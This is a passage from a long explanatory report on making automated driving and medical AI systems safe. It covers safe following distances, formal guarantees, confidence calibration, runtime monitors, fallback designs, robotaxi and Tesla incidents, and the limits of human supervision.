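
or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The first three terms are the distance the rear car travels before it stops, and the last is the distance the front car travels. Suppose both cars are doing 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2, b_min = 4 and b_max = 8 metres per second squared. Then

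d = 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25 ≈ 40 metres

The safe distance depends heavily on these assumptions. If the rear car commits to braking at 8 instead of 4, the distance falls to 13 metres. Cautious assumptions leave gaps that other drivers will cut into, while less cautious ones make the distance too short on a wet road.

RSS also assumes correct perception. If the rule requires a gap of 40 metres and the car overestimates its gap by 5 metres, it can follow at 35 metres, apply the rule correctly to its own measurement, and still hit the stopped car in front at about 14 mph. The RSS paper proposes handling perception separately, by combining sensing systems that fail independently. That helps with a fault in one sensor, but heavy fog can impair cameras and lidar together.

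### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes extending this kind of proof to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts: a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. The proof may show that the probability of harm is below some limit instead of ruling harm out. In the braking study, the world model is the image generator together with the equations of motion, and the specification is that the car must not hit the obstacle.

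Andrew Dickson argued the same year, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof applies to symbols and not to the physical world. To apply it to the world, someone would have to describe the world and measure its present state accurately enough. Supporters reply that a model need not be exact if its builders state its uncertainty honestly, and that AI could help to write and check much larger models than people can. The braking study supports both sides. Its method decided every cell, which an earlier method could not do, but it models one car and one stationary obstacle, and nobody has proved that even this model matches a real camera.

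Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) backed the idea with a £59 million programme, Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple designed. The programme aimed to build AI "gatekeepers" that would check the actions of other AI systems before they took effect, and tools for writing world models and specifications.

### What published guarantees assume

*What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?* (Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin, 2025) examined 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 that offer guarantees for computer-controlled physical systems. It extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions, and labelled each assumption by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model of the system and only 8.5% concerned sensing or perception. Safety guarantees relied on perception assumptions less often than performance guarantees did. Papers that used neural networks seldom stated their assumptions about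 those networks. Many safety guarantees held only if the system started from particular states.

The low share for perception may partly reflect the labelling, since some papers include perception errors in a larger model without listing them separately. But to apply such a guarantee to a real car, an engineer needs an assumption she can test. Li and colleagues point to one good example, a safety proof that holds as long as no more than a stated number of measurements go missing in any window of a given length. An engineer can check this assumption against a recording from the car.

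## Can a system tell when its output should not be trusted?

A safety proof that assumes accurate perception applies to a car only while its perception stays accurate. If fog pushes the errors past the limit assumed in the proof, a part of the system called a runtime monitor has to detect this and trigger a safe response. The simplest monitor uses the confidence score that most networks already output with each answer.

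### What a confidence of 95% means

A classifier gives each class k a score s, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

confidence in class k = e^(sₖ) / Σ e^(sⱼ)

If "tumour" scores 4 and "healthy" scores 1, the confidence in "tumour" is 95%. Doubling both scores would leave the answer the same but raise the confidence to 99.8%. The formula doesn't tie these figures to how often the network is right. Training makes the problem worse, because a network that already classifies its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by making its scores larger.

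A network is calibrated if its confidence matches its success rate. This one, tested on 1,000 images, is not:

| Stated confidence | Images | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 | 70% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 60% |

The average gap, weighted by the number of images, is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 percentage points. Developers can usually shrink this gap by dividing every score by a constant, which they choose using images kept out of training. This lowers the confidence without changing any answer.

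Calibration alone doesn't make a network useful. If six women in 1,000 have cancer, software that gives every woman a 0.6% chance of cancer is perfectly calibrated but can't help identify which women have it. Good calibration on familiar images also doesn't guarantee good calibration on unfamiliar ones. In *OpenMIBOOD*, Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025) trained a network to identify instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its "grasper" answers had an average confidence of 79% on familiar video and 94% on images of robotic instruments that it had never seen.

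If an object detector misses a pedestrian, it may not have drawn a box around her at all, so there is no confidence figure to check.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Out-of-distribution detection methods look for inputs that differ from the training data. A common method records the network's internal values for the training images, then measures how far a new image's values lie from the usual ones. For a single value, this distance is the number of standard deviations from the average. The Mahalanobis distance extends this to thousands of values and accounts for correlations between them.

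An input can be unfamiliar to the network even though it lies within the system's operating conditions. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic sign detector built for Europe. A Chinese sign is outside its operating conditions, and the car could use a map to detect that it has left Europe. But a map can't help with a rare European sign that appeared in only a few training images, because that sign is within the operating conditions.

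Gutbrod and colleagues tested 24 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 14 sets of medical images. The table shows how four of them performed on the images the researchers considered most dangerous, which resemble the training data but differ in something important, such as the disease. The middle column shows how often a method rates an unfamiliar image as stranger than a familiar one; guessing would score 50%. The last column shows the false positive rate, which is the share of unfamiliar images the method accepts as familiar when it correctly classifies 95% of the familiar ones.

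| Method | Correct ranking | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 53% | 91.7% |
| Dropout: repeated runs with random units switched off | 53% | 91.9% |
| ViM: internal values combined with class scores | 81% | 48.8% |
| MDSEns: Mahalanobis distance in many layers | 96% | 12.0% |

Softmax confidence was barely better than guessing. The researchers call the MDSEns result potentially misleading because the method relies heavily on differences between scanners and laboratories. This is a shortcut, much like that of the pneumonia network that recognised the hospital. MDSEns did much worse when the images showed a different type of cell but came from the same scanner and institution.

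### Predicting missed objects

Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, and networks also fail on familiar ones, so some researchers train a monitor to predict failures directly. The monitor in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) predicts when a detector has missed a person. It compares the detector's internal values with those of a large general-purpose vision network and treats a mismatch as a warning.

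With a 5% false positive rate, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images that the monitor accepted, compared with 64.3% in all images. The rate was higher because the monitor rejected images in which the detector was likely to miss someone, not because the detector found more people. A car can't skip a difficult stretch of road in the same way. In photographs of rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of the people in accepted images, compared with 68.3% for an older, simpler method.

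The results on real driving data are worse. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, monitored a lidar detector on 6,019 frames from 150 short drives. In 918 of the frames, the detector missed a road user in a corridor reaching 50 metres ahead of the car, or misplaced one by more than 3 metres. Their monitor tracks the detector's internal values over four frames. The last column of the table is calculated from their figures.

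| Faulty frames caught | Good frames that raise a false alarm | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.9% | 27% |
| 80% | 50.2% | 22% |
| 95% | 75.9% | 18% |

An alarm that sounded on every frame would be right 15% of the time. At the data's rate of two frames per second, the monitor raises a false alarm about every two seconds even at the most lenient of these settings. The detector's own confidence did worse than guessing, probably because frames with a missed object also tend to contain more objects, and one of them usually gets a high score. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a lightweight supervisory signal, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

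### Comparing several networks

An ensemble is a group of networks trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. If five of them each give a 60% chance that a shape is a pedestrian, the image is probably ambiguous. If they give 99%, 98%, 90%, 10% and 3%, the average is still 60%, but the disagreement suggests that the training data did not determine how to classify such an image.

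In 2019, Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues at Google compared ensembles with other ways of estimating uncertainty. Ensembles generally did best on shifted data, but every method became less reliable as the shift grew. Networks trained on the same data can also learn the same shortcut and agree on the wrong answer. Running five networks takes five times as much computing as running one. Dropout imitates an ensemble with a single network, but it was no better than softmax confidence in the medical tests.

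### A guarantee from past cases

Conformal prediction gives a set of possible answers instead of one, and makes the set large enough to include the correct one at a chosen rate. Suppose a hospital will accept sets that leave out the correct diagnosis 10% of the time. It has 999 X-rays with confirmed diagnoses that were not used in training.

1. For each X-ray, compute a score: 1 minus the network's confidence in the correct diagnosis. A high score means that the network did badly.
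2. Sort the scores and take the 900th smallest as the threshold. With n cases and an error target α, the position is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up if necessary, which here is 1,000 × 0.9 = 900.
3. For a new X-ray, compute the same score for every possible diagnosis, and include each diagnosis whose score is no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the set includes every diagnosis with a confidence of at least 15%. If the network assigns a patient 55% for pneumonia, 30% for heart failure, 10% for cancer and 5% for healthy, the set is {pneumonia, heart failure}. The hospital might act on the diagnosis if the set contains only one, and refer the patient to a specialist if it contains more.

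The new patient's correct diagnosis also has a score, which makes 1,000 scores in all. If the cases are exchangeable, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 1,000. It falls within the threshold if its rank is 900 or lower, so the set contains the correct diagnosis with probability 900/1,000 = 90%. Ties can only raise this figure. The argument holds even if the network is badly calibrated, although a poor network produces longer sets.

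The 90% is an average over patients and over possible calibration sets. With a given calibration set of 999 cases, the true rate will usually lie between 88% and 92%. The rate for a particular kind of patient can be much lower. If the prediction sets contain the correct answer for 95% of common cases, which make up nine-tenths of the patients, and for only 45% of rare ones, the average is still 90%. A hospital can compute a separate threshold for each group it knows about, but with a 10% error target it needs at least nine confirmed cases per group to get a threshold. Rina Foygel Barber and colleagues showed in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee the rate for each patient unless its prediction sets are too large to be useful.

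The guarantee also does not apply separately to sets with a single diagnosis, which are the ones a hospital would most like to trust. Suppose the sets miss the correct diagnosis for 100 of 1,000 patients. If 600 patients get a single diagnosis and the other 400 get longer sets that always include the correct one, all 100 errors fall among the 600, so one in six single diagnoses is wrong.

The guarantee no longer applies after a distribution shift. If the hospital buys a new scanner, the new X-rays are not exchangeable with the 999 old ones, and the true rate could be 70% with no sign of it in the sets. Similarly, a calibration set of 999 successive video frames from one sunny drive contains little evidence about the next drive.

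### Drift over weeks

Some changes are too gradual to show up in a single image. Hospitals and carmakers can look for them by tracking statistics over time, such as the average brightness of the images or the share of cases the software flags.

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a week, six of whom have cancer, and its software normally flags 30 women and misses 20% of the cancers. If a new X-ray machine raises the number of flags to 50 a week, the clinic will notice within a week or so. But if the software starts to miss 40% of the cancers, it will flag only 1.2 fewer women a week on average, and the weekly count typically varies by about five by chance. The clinic would need about a year and a half of data to distinguish the drop from chance.

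The number of missed cancers would double, from 1.2 to 2.4 a week. Two months of screening would make the increase obvious if the clinic knew which cancers it had missed, but doctors may take up to two years to diagnose the women affected, sometimes at another hospital. Asking experts to re-read a random sample helps less than one might expect, because 200 mammograms contain only about one cancer.

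Several methods try to estimate a network's accuracy without the true answers. *ODP-Bench* (2025) tested ten of them with 1,444 trained networks on 29 datasets. The methods worked for some kinds of data shift, such as synthetic corruption, but were not reliable across complex real-world shifts.

With cars, the correct answer is often available sooner. If a detector misses a pedestrian at 60 metres but detects her at 20, the recording shows the earlier mistake. If it never detects her, the mistake goes unnoticed unless a person reviews the recording or there is a crash.

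### Handing over to something simpler

In a clinic, a system can respond to an alarm by abstaining and referring the case, as the retinal software does with unreadable photographs. This is safe as long as a clinician can review the case soon enough. A moving car needs a fallback within seconds, and a human driver may not be ready to take over.

Lui Sha described the best-known design for this, the simplex architecture, in 2001. A complex controller that nobody can fully verify normally runs the system, and a switch hands control to a simple, verified controller before the situation becomes unrecoverable. Suppose a car's simple controller can always brake at 6 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 20²/(2 × 6) ≈ 33 metres to stop. If the switch checks ten times a second, the car can travel another 2 metres between checks, so the switch must act when an obstacle is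 about 35 metres away. Engineers then have to verify only the switch and the simple controller.

The timing of the switch to a fallback matters as much as its accuracy. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested monitors with a planner that contained deliberate faults. Without a monitor, the car completed 44% of its missions. A monitor that checked only the current state detected 41% of the faults and triggered many fallbacks, but the car still completed only 44% of its missions. The framework's own monitor predicts where each command will lead and can reject it before the car carries it out, which consistently raised the success rate.

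The simplex design also assumes that the switch has the correct distance to the obstacle. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that checking an action against a faulty model of the world achieves nothing. The design works well for a drone that must stay inside a fixed area, because conventional navigation can check its position. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest changing the task where possible, for instance by giving an autonomous shuttle its own track so that it no longer needs elaborate perception.

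On ordinary roads, the nearest equivalent is a conventional emergency brake with its own simple sensing, but it protects against only some dangers. Bloomfield and Rushby cite American Automobile Association tests in which current emergency brakes helped somewhat against rear-end collisions but not at all against sideways collisions at intersections.

### When stopping is the hazard

A stationary car on a freeway is dangerous to everyone behind it. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 114 metres to stop. If a lorry hides the car until she is 60 metres from it, she hits the car at about 57 mph.

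On 31 March 2026, more than 100 Baidu robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that one stood in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. Gioino (2026) reports that passengers were trapped for up to two hours. Police reported no injuries, but according to *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026), online videos showed some of the cars being hit from behind.

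Police said only that the cause was a "system malfunction". Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost contact with Baidu's servers than had a fault in the driving software, and that they should have pulled over. 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a column on a Chinese news site, says the lost connection triggered the cars' "minimal risk" strategy, which was to stop where they were. If so, the fallback worked as designed and created the hazard. The column adds that a draft national standard would require cars to handle a lost connection safely on their own. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended robotaxi authorisations after the incident and had restored them by July.

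False alarms can therefore cause more crashes than a monitor prevents. Suppose a car makes one mistake that would cause a crash every 10 million freeway miles, and a monitor catches 90% of these mistakes but also stops the car needlessly once every 10,000 miles. Over 10 million miles, it prevents 0.9 crashes and causes 1,000 unneeded stops. If one in 500 of those stops leads to a crash, the monitor causes two crashes. Slowing down gradually or pulling onto the shoulder lowers that risk, so the car might slow down for a weak alarm and stop only for a strong one.

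Too weak a response is also dangerous. According to a recall letter from NHTSA (2026), Waymo's software might slow the car for standing water on a fast road but then drive into it. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that one stated reason the cars entered the zones was that they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards.

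### Do two channels multiply reliability?

If a camera system and a lidar system each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, both will miss the same pedestrian one time in a million only if their failures are independent. Suppose instead that 1% of pedestrians are hard to detect, perhaps because of fog, and that each system misses a random 10% of those and none of the others. Each still misses one in 1,000 overall, but both miss the same pedestrian in 1% × 10% × 10% of cases, or one in 10,000, which is 100 times as often.

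In general, if θ is the chance that a system fails on a given input, and θ varies from input to input in the same way for both systems, then

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplying the systems' failure probabilities gives the correct probability that they all fail together only if every input is equally difficult. If some inputs are harder than others, the result is wrong even when the systems have no common part or designer.

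In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a conventional program fail independently. They had 27 people each write a program to the same specification, then ran all the versions on a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Neural networks trained on the same data have even more in common. In 2019, Horia Mania and colleagues found that image classifiers agree with one another much more often than their accuracy alone would imply.

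Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a combination of diverse systems is generally more reliable than a single one, but say there is no feasible way to show that the systems fail independently. By the rule of three, confirming a joint failure rate of one in a million would take about 3 million independent encounters without a joint failure. A self-driving car may need a far lower rate.

Engineers can use disagreement between channels as an alarm. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the outputs of different perception models and adds a second monitor for unfamiliar scenes, though its first evaluation was only qualitative. Comparing the models can't reveal a mistake that both make. If the car's rule is to brake when either channel detects an obstacle, it misses fewer obstacles but also brakes for false alarms from either channel.

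A system that combines sensors badly can fail to use correct detections. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had cameras, radar and lidar, and it first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. As Bloomfield and Rushby recount, the system then classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object as it switched between sensors and interpretations, and it never established a path for her.

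Fleets can also have a single point of failure. The cars in Wuhan each had their own sensors and computer, but they still stopped together. Many of Waymo's cars stopped in San Francisco in December 2025 because of a power cut.

Bloomfield and Rushby would still use diverse channels, as nuclear plants do. A plant has a normal control system, a separate system that intervenes to keep it within safe limits, and a simple, thoroughly verified shutdown system. Engineers base the safety claim on the shutdown system rather than multiplying the failure rates of all three. The other two make shutdowns rare, which in a car would mean fewer emergency stops in traffic.

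## Does human supervision keep the system under control?

Most clinics and supervised cars rely on a person to catch the software's mistakes, whereas a nuclear plant has a simple shutdown system to fall back on. To be an effective safeguard, the person has to notice that something is wrong, understand what it is, and have the time and authority to correct it. They also have to keep the skills to do this while the software does most of the work.

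A weakness at any step limits the protection. If a driver notices 90% of dangerous errors, understands 90% of the ones she notices, and reacts in time to 90% of the ones she understands, she prevents 0.9³, or about 73%, of the dangerous errors.

### Noticing a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, measured it in 27 radiologists, who each read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. In fact, the researchers had chosen the suggestions. Each was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

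| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The experiment compared wrong suggestions with correct ones rather than with no suggestions, so part of the gap comes from correct suggestions helping the radiologists. Choosing the wrong category also does not always mean missing a cancer. Still, the radiologists could see the whole image, and even the most experienced misclassified more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions.

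An eye-tracking study suggests one reason human supervision can fail. When the software failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that radiologists found fell from 71% to 39%, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The radiologists also spent less time looking at these cases. They seem to have treated the missing mark as a sign that there was no cancer, which makes a second reader much less useful.

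*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that false alarms from AI influenced inexperienced readers more than the most experienced ones. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on 20 brain scans with and without AI. For scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of readings as unremarkable without AI but only 23% with AI. The most experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

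Warnings may not stop people from relying on faulty software. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* describes an experiment with chest X-rays in which clinicians followed incorrect advice even after researchers had told them the system was unreliable. People can also reject good advice, which *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper by radiology societies, calls algorithmic aversion.

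### Watching a car drive itself

A radiologist has to reach a decision on every case, but the driver of a Level 2 car may have nothing to do for an hour and then have to act within seconds. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that even highly motivated people can't watch attentively for long when almost nothing happens.

Better software can make supervision worse. Suppose a car makes a dangerous error every 100 miles, and its driver, who has learned to expect errors, misses one in 1,000. One error gets past her every 100,000 miles. An update then makes errors 50 times rarer, at one every 5,000 miles, but she relaxes and misses one in ten. Now an error gets past her every 50,000 miles, twice as often as before the update.

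Drivers can also watch the road without realising that they need to act. In 2018, Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a car on a test track for about half an hour. The car drove almost perfectly until it headed for a stationary car or a rubbish bag in its lane. Twenty-one of the drivers (28%) hit the object, although they were looking at it and had been getting reminders to pay attention. Many had assumed the car would avoid it.

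A driver who does understand still needs time to take over. A 2019 review by Bo Zhang and colleagues covered 129 experiments in which drivers were prompted to take over from automated cars. The average response took about 2.7 seconds, in which a car at 65 mph travels 78 metres. In a simulator study by Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton, 26 drivers who could choose when to take over took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that after drivers took over, their steering needed 35 to 40 seconds to become stable again.

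These experiments mostly tested drivers who received a clear request to take over. In a Level 2 car, the software often gives no warning because it has not detected its own mistake.

### What driver monitoring achieves

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by checking for hands on the wheel or, more recently, by tracking their eyes with a camera. Crashes involving Autopilot, Tesla's older driver assistance system, show that hands on the wheel are little proof of attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. In 109 of the frontal crashes, the agency could work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The hazard would have been visible for at least five seconds in 59 of these crashes, including 19 in which it would have been visible for at least ten. Among 135 crashes with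 data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

These figures exclude cases where a driver stepped in successfully, so they can't show what share of Autopilot's errors drivers miss. They do show that drivers often had time to react. In an earlier group of 11 crashes, mostly at emergency scenes, the drivers had also met the system's requirements for attention. NHTSA found that every car had registered hands on the wheel, yet no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact.

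Attention warnings change drivers' behaviour, but partly for the worse. In a 2024 study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), 14 people drove about 12,000 miles with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 warnings. They soon learned to respond before the warnings escalated, usually by nudging the wheel, but they also spent more time on other activities just before and after the warnings.

Tesla disagreed with NHTSA's analysis but recalled about 2 million cars in December 2023 to strengthen Autopilot's alerts and checks. Transport Topics' *NHTSA Investigates Whether Tesla Autopilot Recall Did Enough* reports that Tesla told the agency of 20 crashes that apparently happened after the update went out. The crash rate can't be calculated without the mileage, so it is unclear from this count whether the update lowered it. NHTSA also found that one part of the remedy, a simpler way to switch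 Autopilot on, was off by default in cars already on the road, and that drivers could change the setting while driving.

Tesla now relies mainly on a cabin camera to monitor drivers. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the owner's manual says the monitoring will not work in poor light, or if the driver wears sunglasses or a hat that hides the eyes. A working camera can detect a sleeping driver, but it couldn't have identified the drivers in the Volvo experiment who looked straight at the obstacle.

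### Tesla's Full Self-Driving

NHTSA's investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD) in poor visibility now also concerns the driver. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall demand. The analysis covers about 3.2 million cars. In its July letter, NHTSA wrote that drivers in the nine known crashes may not have realised that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

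In the letter, NHTSA asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert in 2024 from red to yellow and removed its chime. A quieter alert annoys drivers less but makes it harder for them to notice when they are needed. NHTSA also asks which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, and lists 15 public statements for the company to explain. In one, Elon Musk replied to a driver who asked about texting: "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Another promoted a video of a man making espresso on the road. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August, and the agency has not announced that it found a defect.

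A separate investigation concerns cars that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech* (Ott, 2026) reports that the investigation covered 62 complaints by December 2025, and that many drivers in these accidents said the car gave no warning. Tesla argues that it has repeatedly told drivers to be ready to intervene at all times.

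On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through flares and cones near Fairfield, California, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver told police he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on, according to CBS News' *Video shows Tesla hit CHP car on I-80 in Fairfield*. Investigators have not confirmed that the system was active. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) described three fatal crashes from federal filings in which one of the systems was engaged. A system can be engaged during a crash without having caused it, and the published records are heavily redacted.

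Tesla argues that drivers crash less with FSD than without it. That could be true even if supervision often fails, because the software also prevents human mistakes. But Senator Markey's office (2026), citing a Reuters investigation, calls the analysis behind the claim weak and misleading. NHTSA had found a similar problem with Autopilot. Tesla learned mainly of crashes that set off an airbag or a similar device, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Nobody outside the company can yet say whether a driver using FSD is safer than an unassisted driver in the same car on the same roads.

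### The school bus in Austin

A remote assistant has a different problem from a bored driver, because the car contacts her when it needs help. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes how an empty Waymo encountered a school bus in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. The bus was picking up children with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out.

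The Waymo stopped, as the law required, and sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The board has not yet determined the probable cause of this incident or the similar ones that led to Waymo's recall.

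The assistant had only given advice, whereas a remote driver steers and brakes from a distance and so depends on the connection at every moment. If the video takes a quarter of a second to reach her and her command takes as long to return, a car at 30 mph travels about 7 metres during the delay, in addition to the distance it covers while she reacts. Advice avoids this problem because the car can wait for an answer.

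But advice can determine what a car does. In Austin, the software made the final decision to move, but only after a person gave a wrong answer to a factual question, and the safety board reported no other reason for the change. The human's mistake therefore seems to have reversed the car's correct decision to wait. Waymo could reduce this risk by requiring stronger evidence to pass a possible school bus than to keep waiting for it, since a needless wait does little harm.

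Assistants can also do more than answer questions. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that after a Waymo hit a student near a school in Santa Monica, an assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to move to the kerb. Directing the car is more like giving an instruction than advice, but it is not remote driving if the car steered itself there. Both actions came after the collision. An assistant who learns of a danger only when the car asks for help can't protect anyone from an error the car hasn't detected.

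### Losing the skill

A supervisor who rarely does the task herself may become worse at it. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In 2025, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, either before or after the centres introduced detection software. The share of examinations in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

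The researchers did not assign examinations at random, so something else, such as the patients or the workload, may have changed at the same time. When doctors did use AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which is also below the earlier rate without AI and would be odd if the loss of skill were the only change.

Learners may benefit from the same software. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared six endoscopists after their training and found that those who had learned with AI performed better on quality measures. A system that points out polyps may teach beginners what to look for, but it may also lead experts to look less carefully. Six doctors are too few to settle the matter, and *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* describes the evidence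 on both effects as scarce.

Whether a loss of skill matters depends partly on how much the software helps when it is on. One randomised trial, *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical practice*, found no significant gain in the adenoma detection rate, but it cites an Italian trial in which the rate rose from 40% to 54%. A hospital might reasonably accept some loss of unaided skill for a gain that large if it were confident that the software would always be available.

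### When does a person improve the result?

Let a be the share of cases that the software gets right, c the share of its errors that the person corrects, and r the share of its right answers that she wrongly changes. Together they get

a(1 − r) + (1 − a)c

of the cases right. This is better than the software alone only if r is less than c(1 − a)/a. For a person who corrects half of the software's errors, the limits are:

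| Software alone is right | Right answers she may spoil |
|---|---|
| 70% | 21% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

The better the software, the more selective its supervisor has to be. (The formula treats all errors as equally bad. A radiologist who causes ten needless recalls but catches one cancer may lower accuracy and still help patients.)

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments from medicine and many other fields. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both when the people were better than the AI, but adding a person made the results worse when the AI was better. Many of the studies used short tasks and older systems, so the averages don't predict the result for a particular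 clinic.

Trials with language models have given similar results. In 2024, Ethan Goh and colleagues asked 50 doctors to diagnose written cases. Those with access to GPT-4, since superseded, scored 76%, and those with only conventional resources scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors gained almost nothing from access to a model that outscored them. In a later trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, 70 clinicians used a system designed for collaboration, and scores rose from 75% without AI to between 82% and 85% with it. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the clinicians using it could be due to chance.

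Doctors who learn to use AI advice may also follow it when it is wrong. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on AI. Doctors who received flawless advice scored 84.9%, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored 73.3%. Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work, such as deciding what to ask the patient. The Kenyan trial tested a language model with real patients, but found no clear effect on treatment failure.

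### Designs that divide the work differently

People should be able to tell when to pay attention if a display shows them how confident the software is. Tove Helldin and colleagues tested this in 2013 with 59 drivers in a simulator. Drivers who could see the car's uncertainty in snow took over faster when necessary, but also spent more time looking away from the road. Looking away more is dangerous unless the display is reliable, and most networks' confidence figures are not reliable enough on unfamiliar images.

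If people judge a case before they see the AI's answer, their first judgement can't copy it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that people relied less on wrong suggestions when the design made them think before accepting one, for instance by deciding for themselves first. People liked these designs least, however. Everett's trial compared the two orders. Clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, and those who gave their own first scored 82%, a difference that chance could explain. Judging first probably helps most when the AI is often wrong, and the AI in that trial was usually right.

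In PRAIM, a German study of breast screening in practice published in 2025, software supervised radiologists by warning them if they had judged a mammogram normal but it had rated the image highly suspicious. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 3,959 warnings, and 204 of the women in those accepted cases turned out to have cancer. Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, but they chose when to use it, so the groups may have differed.

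One way to supervise an AI system is to send only selected cases to a person. In the MASAI trial, a second radiologist read only the mammograms that the AI scored highest. With this selection, the radiologist can spend longer on each case, and a larger share of the cases show disease, which makes it easier to stay alert. But she can't correct an error in a case she never sees, so the selection rule limits how safe the method can be.

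A car and its driver can both steer at once instead of handing the task back and forth. In a 2015 simulator study with 32 drivers, Sebastiaan Petermeijer and colleagues found that continuous guidance through the steering wheel improved lane keeping, but that drivers did worse for a while when the guidance suddenly stopped. How the system responds to a driver's correction also matters. NHTSA found that Tesla's Autopilot resisted drivers who tried to steer and then switched its own steering off, while competing systems gave way and resumed afterwards. In 55 crashes, the Tesla driver seemed to have switched off the steering without realising it, while the cruise control stayed on. Most of these crashes followed within five seconds.

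### Should the human be removed?

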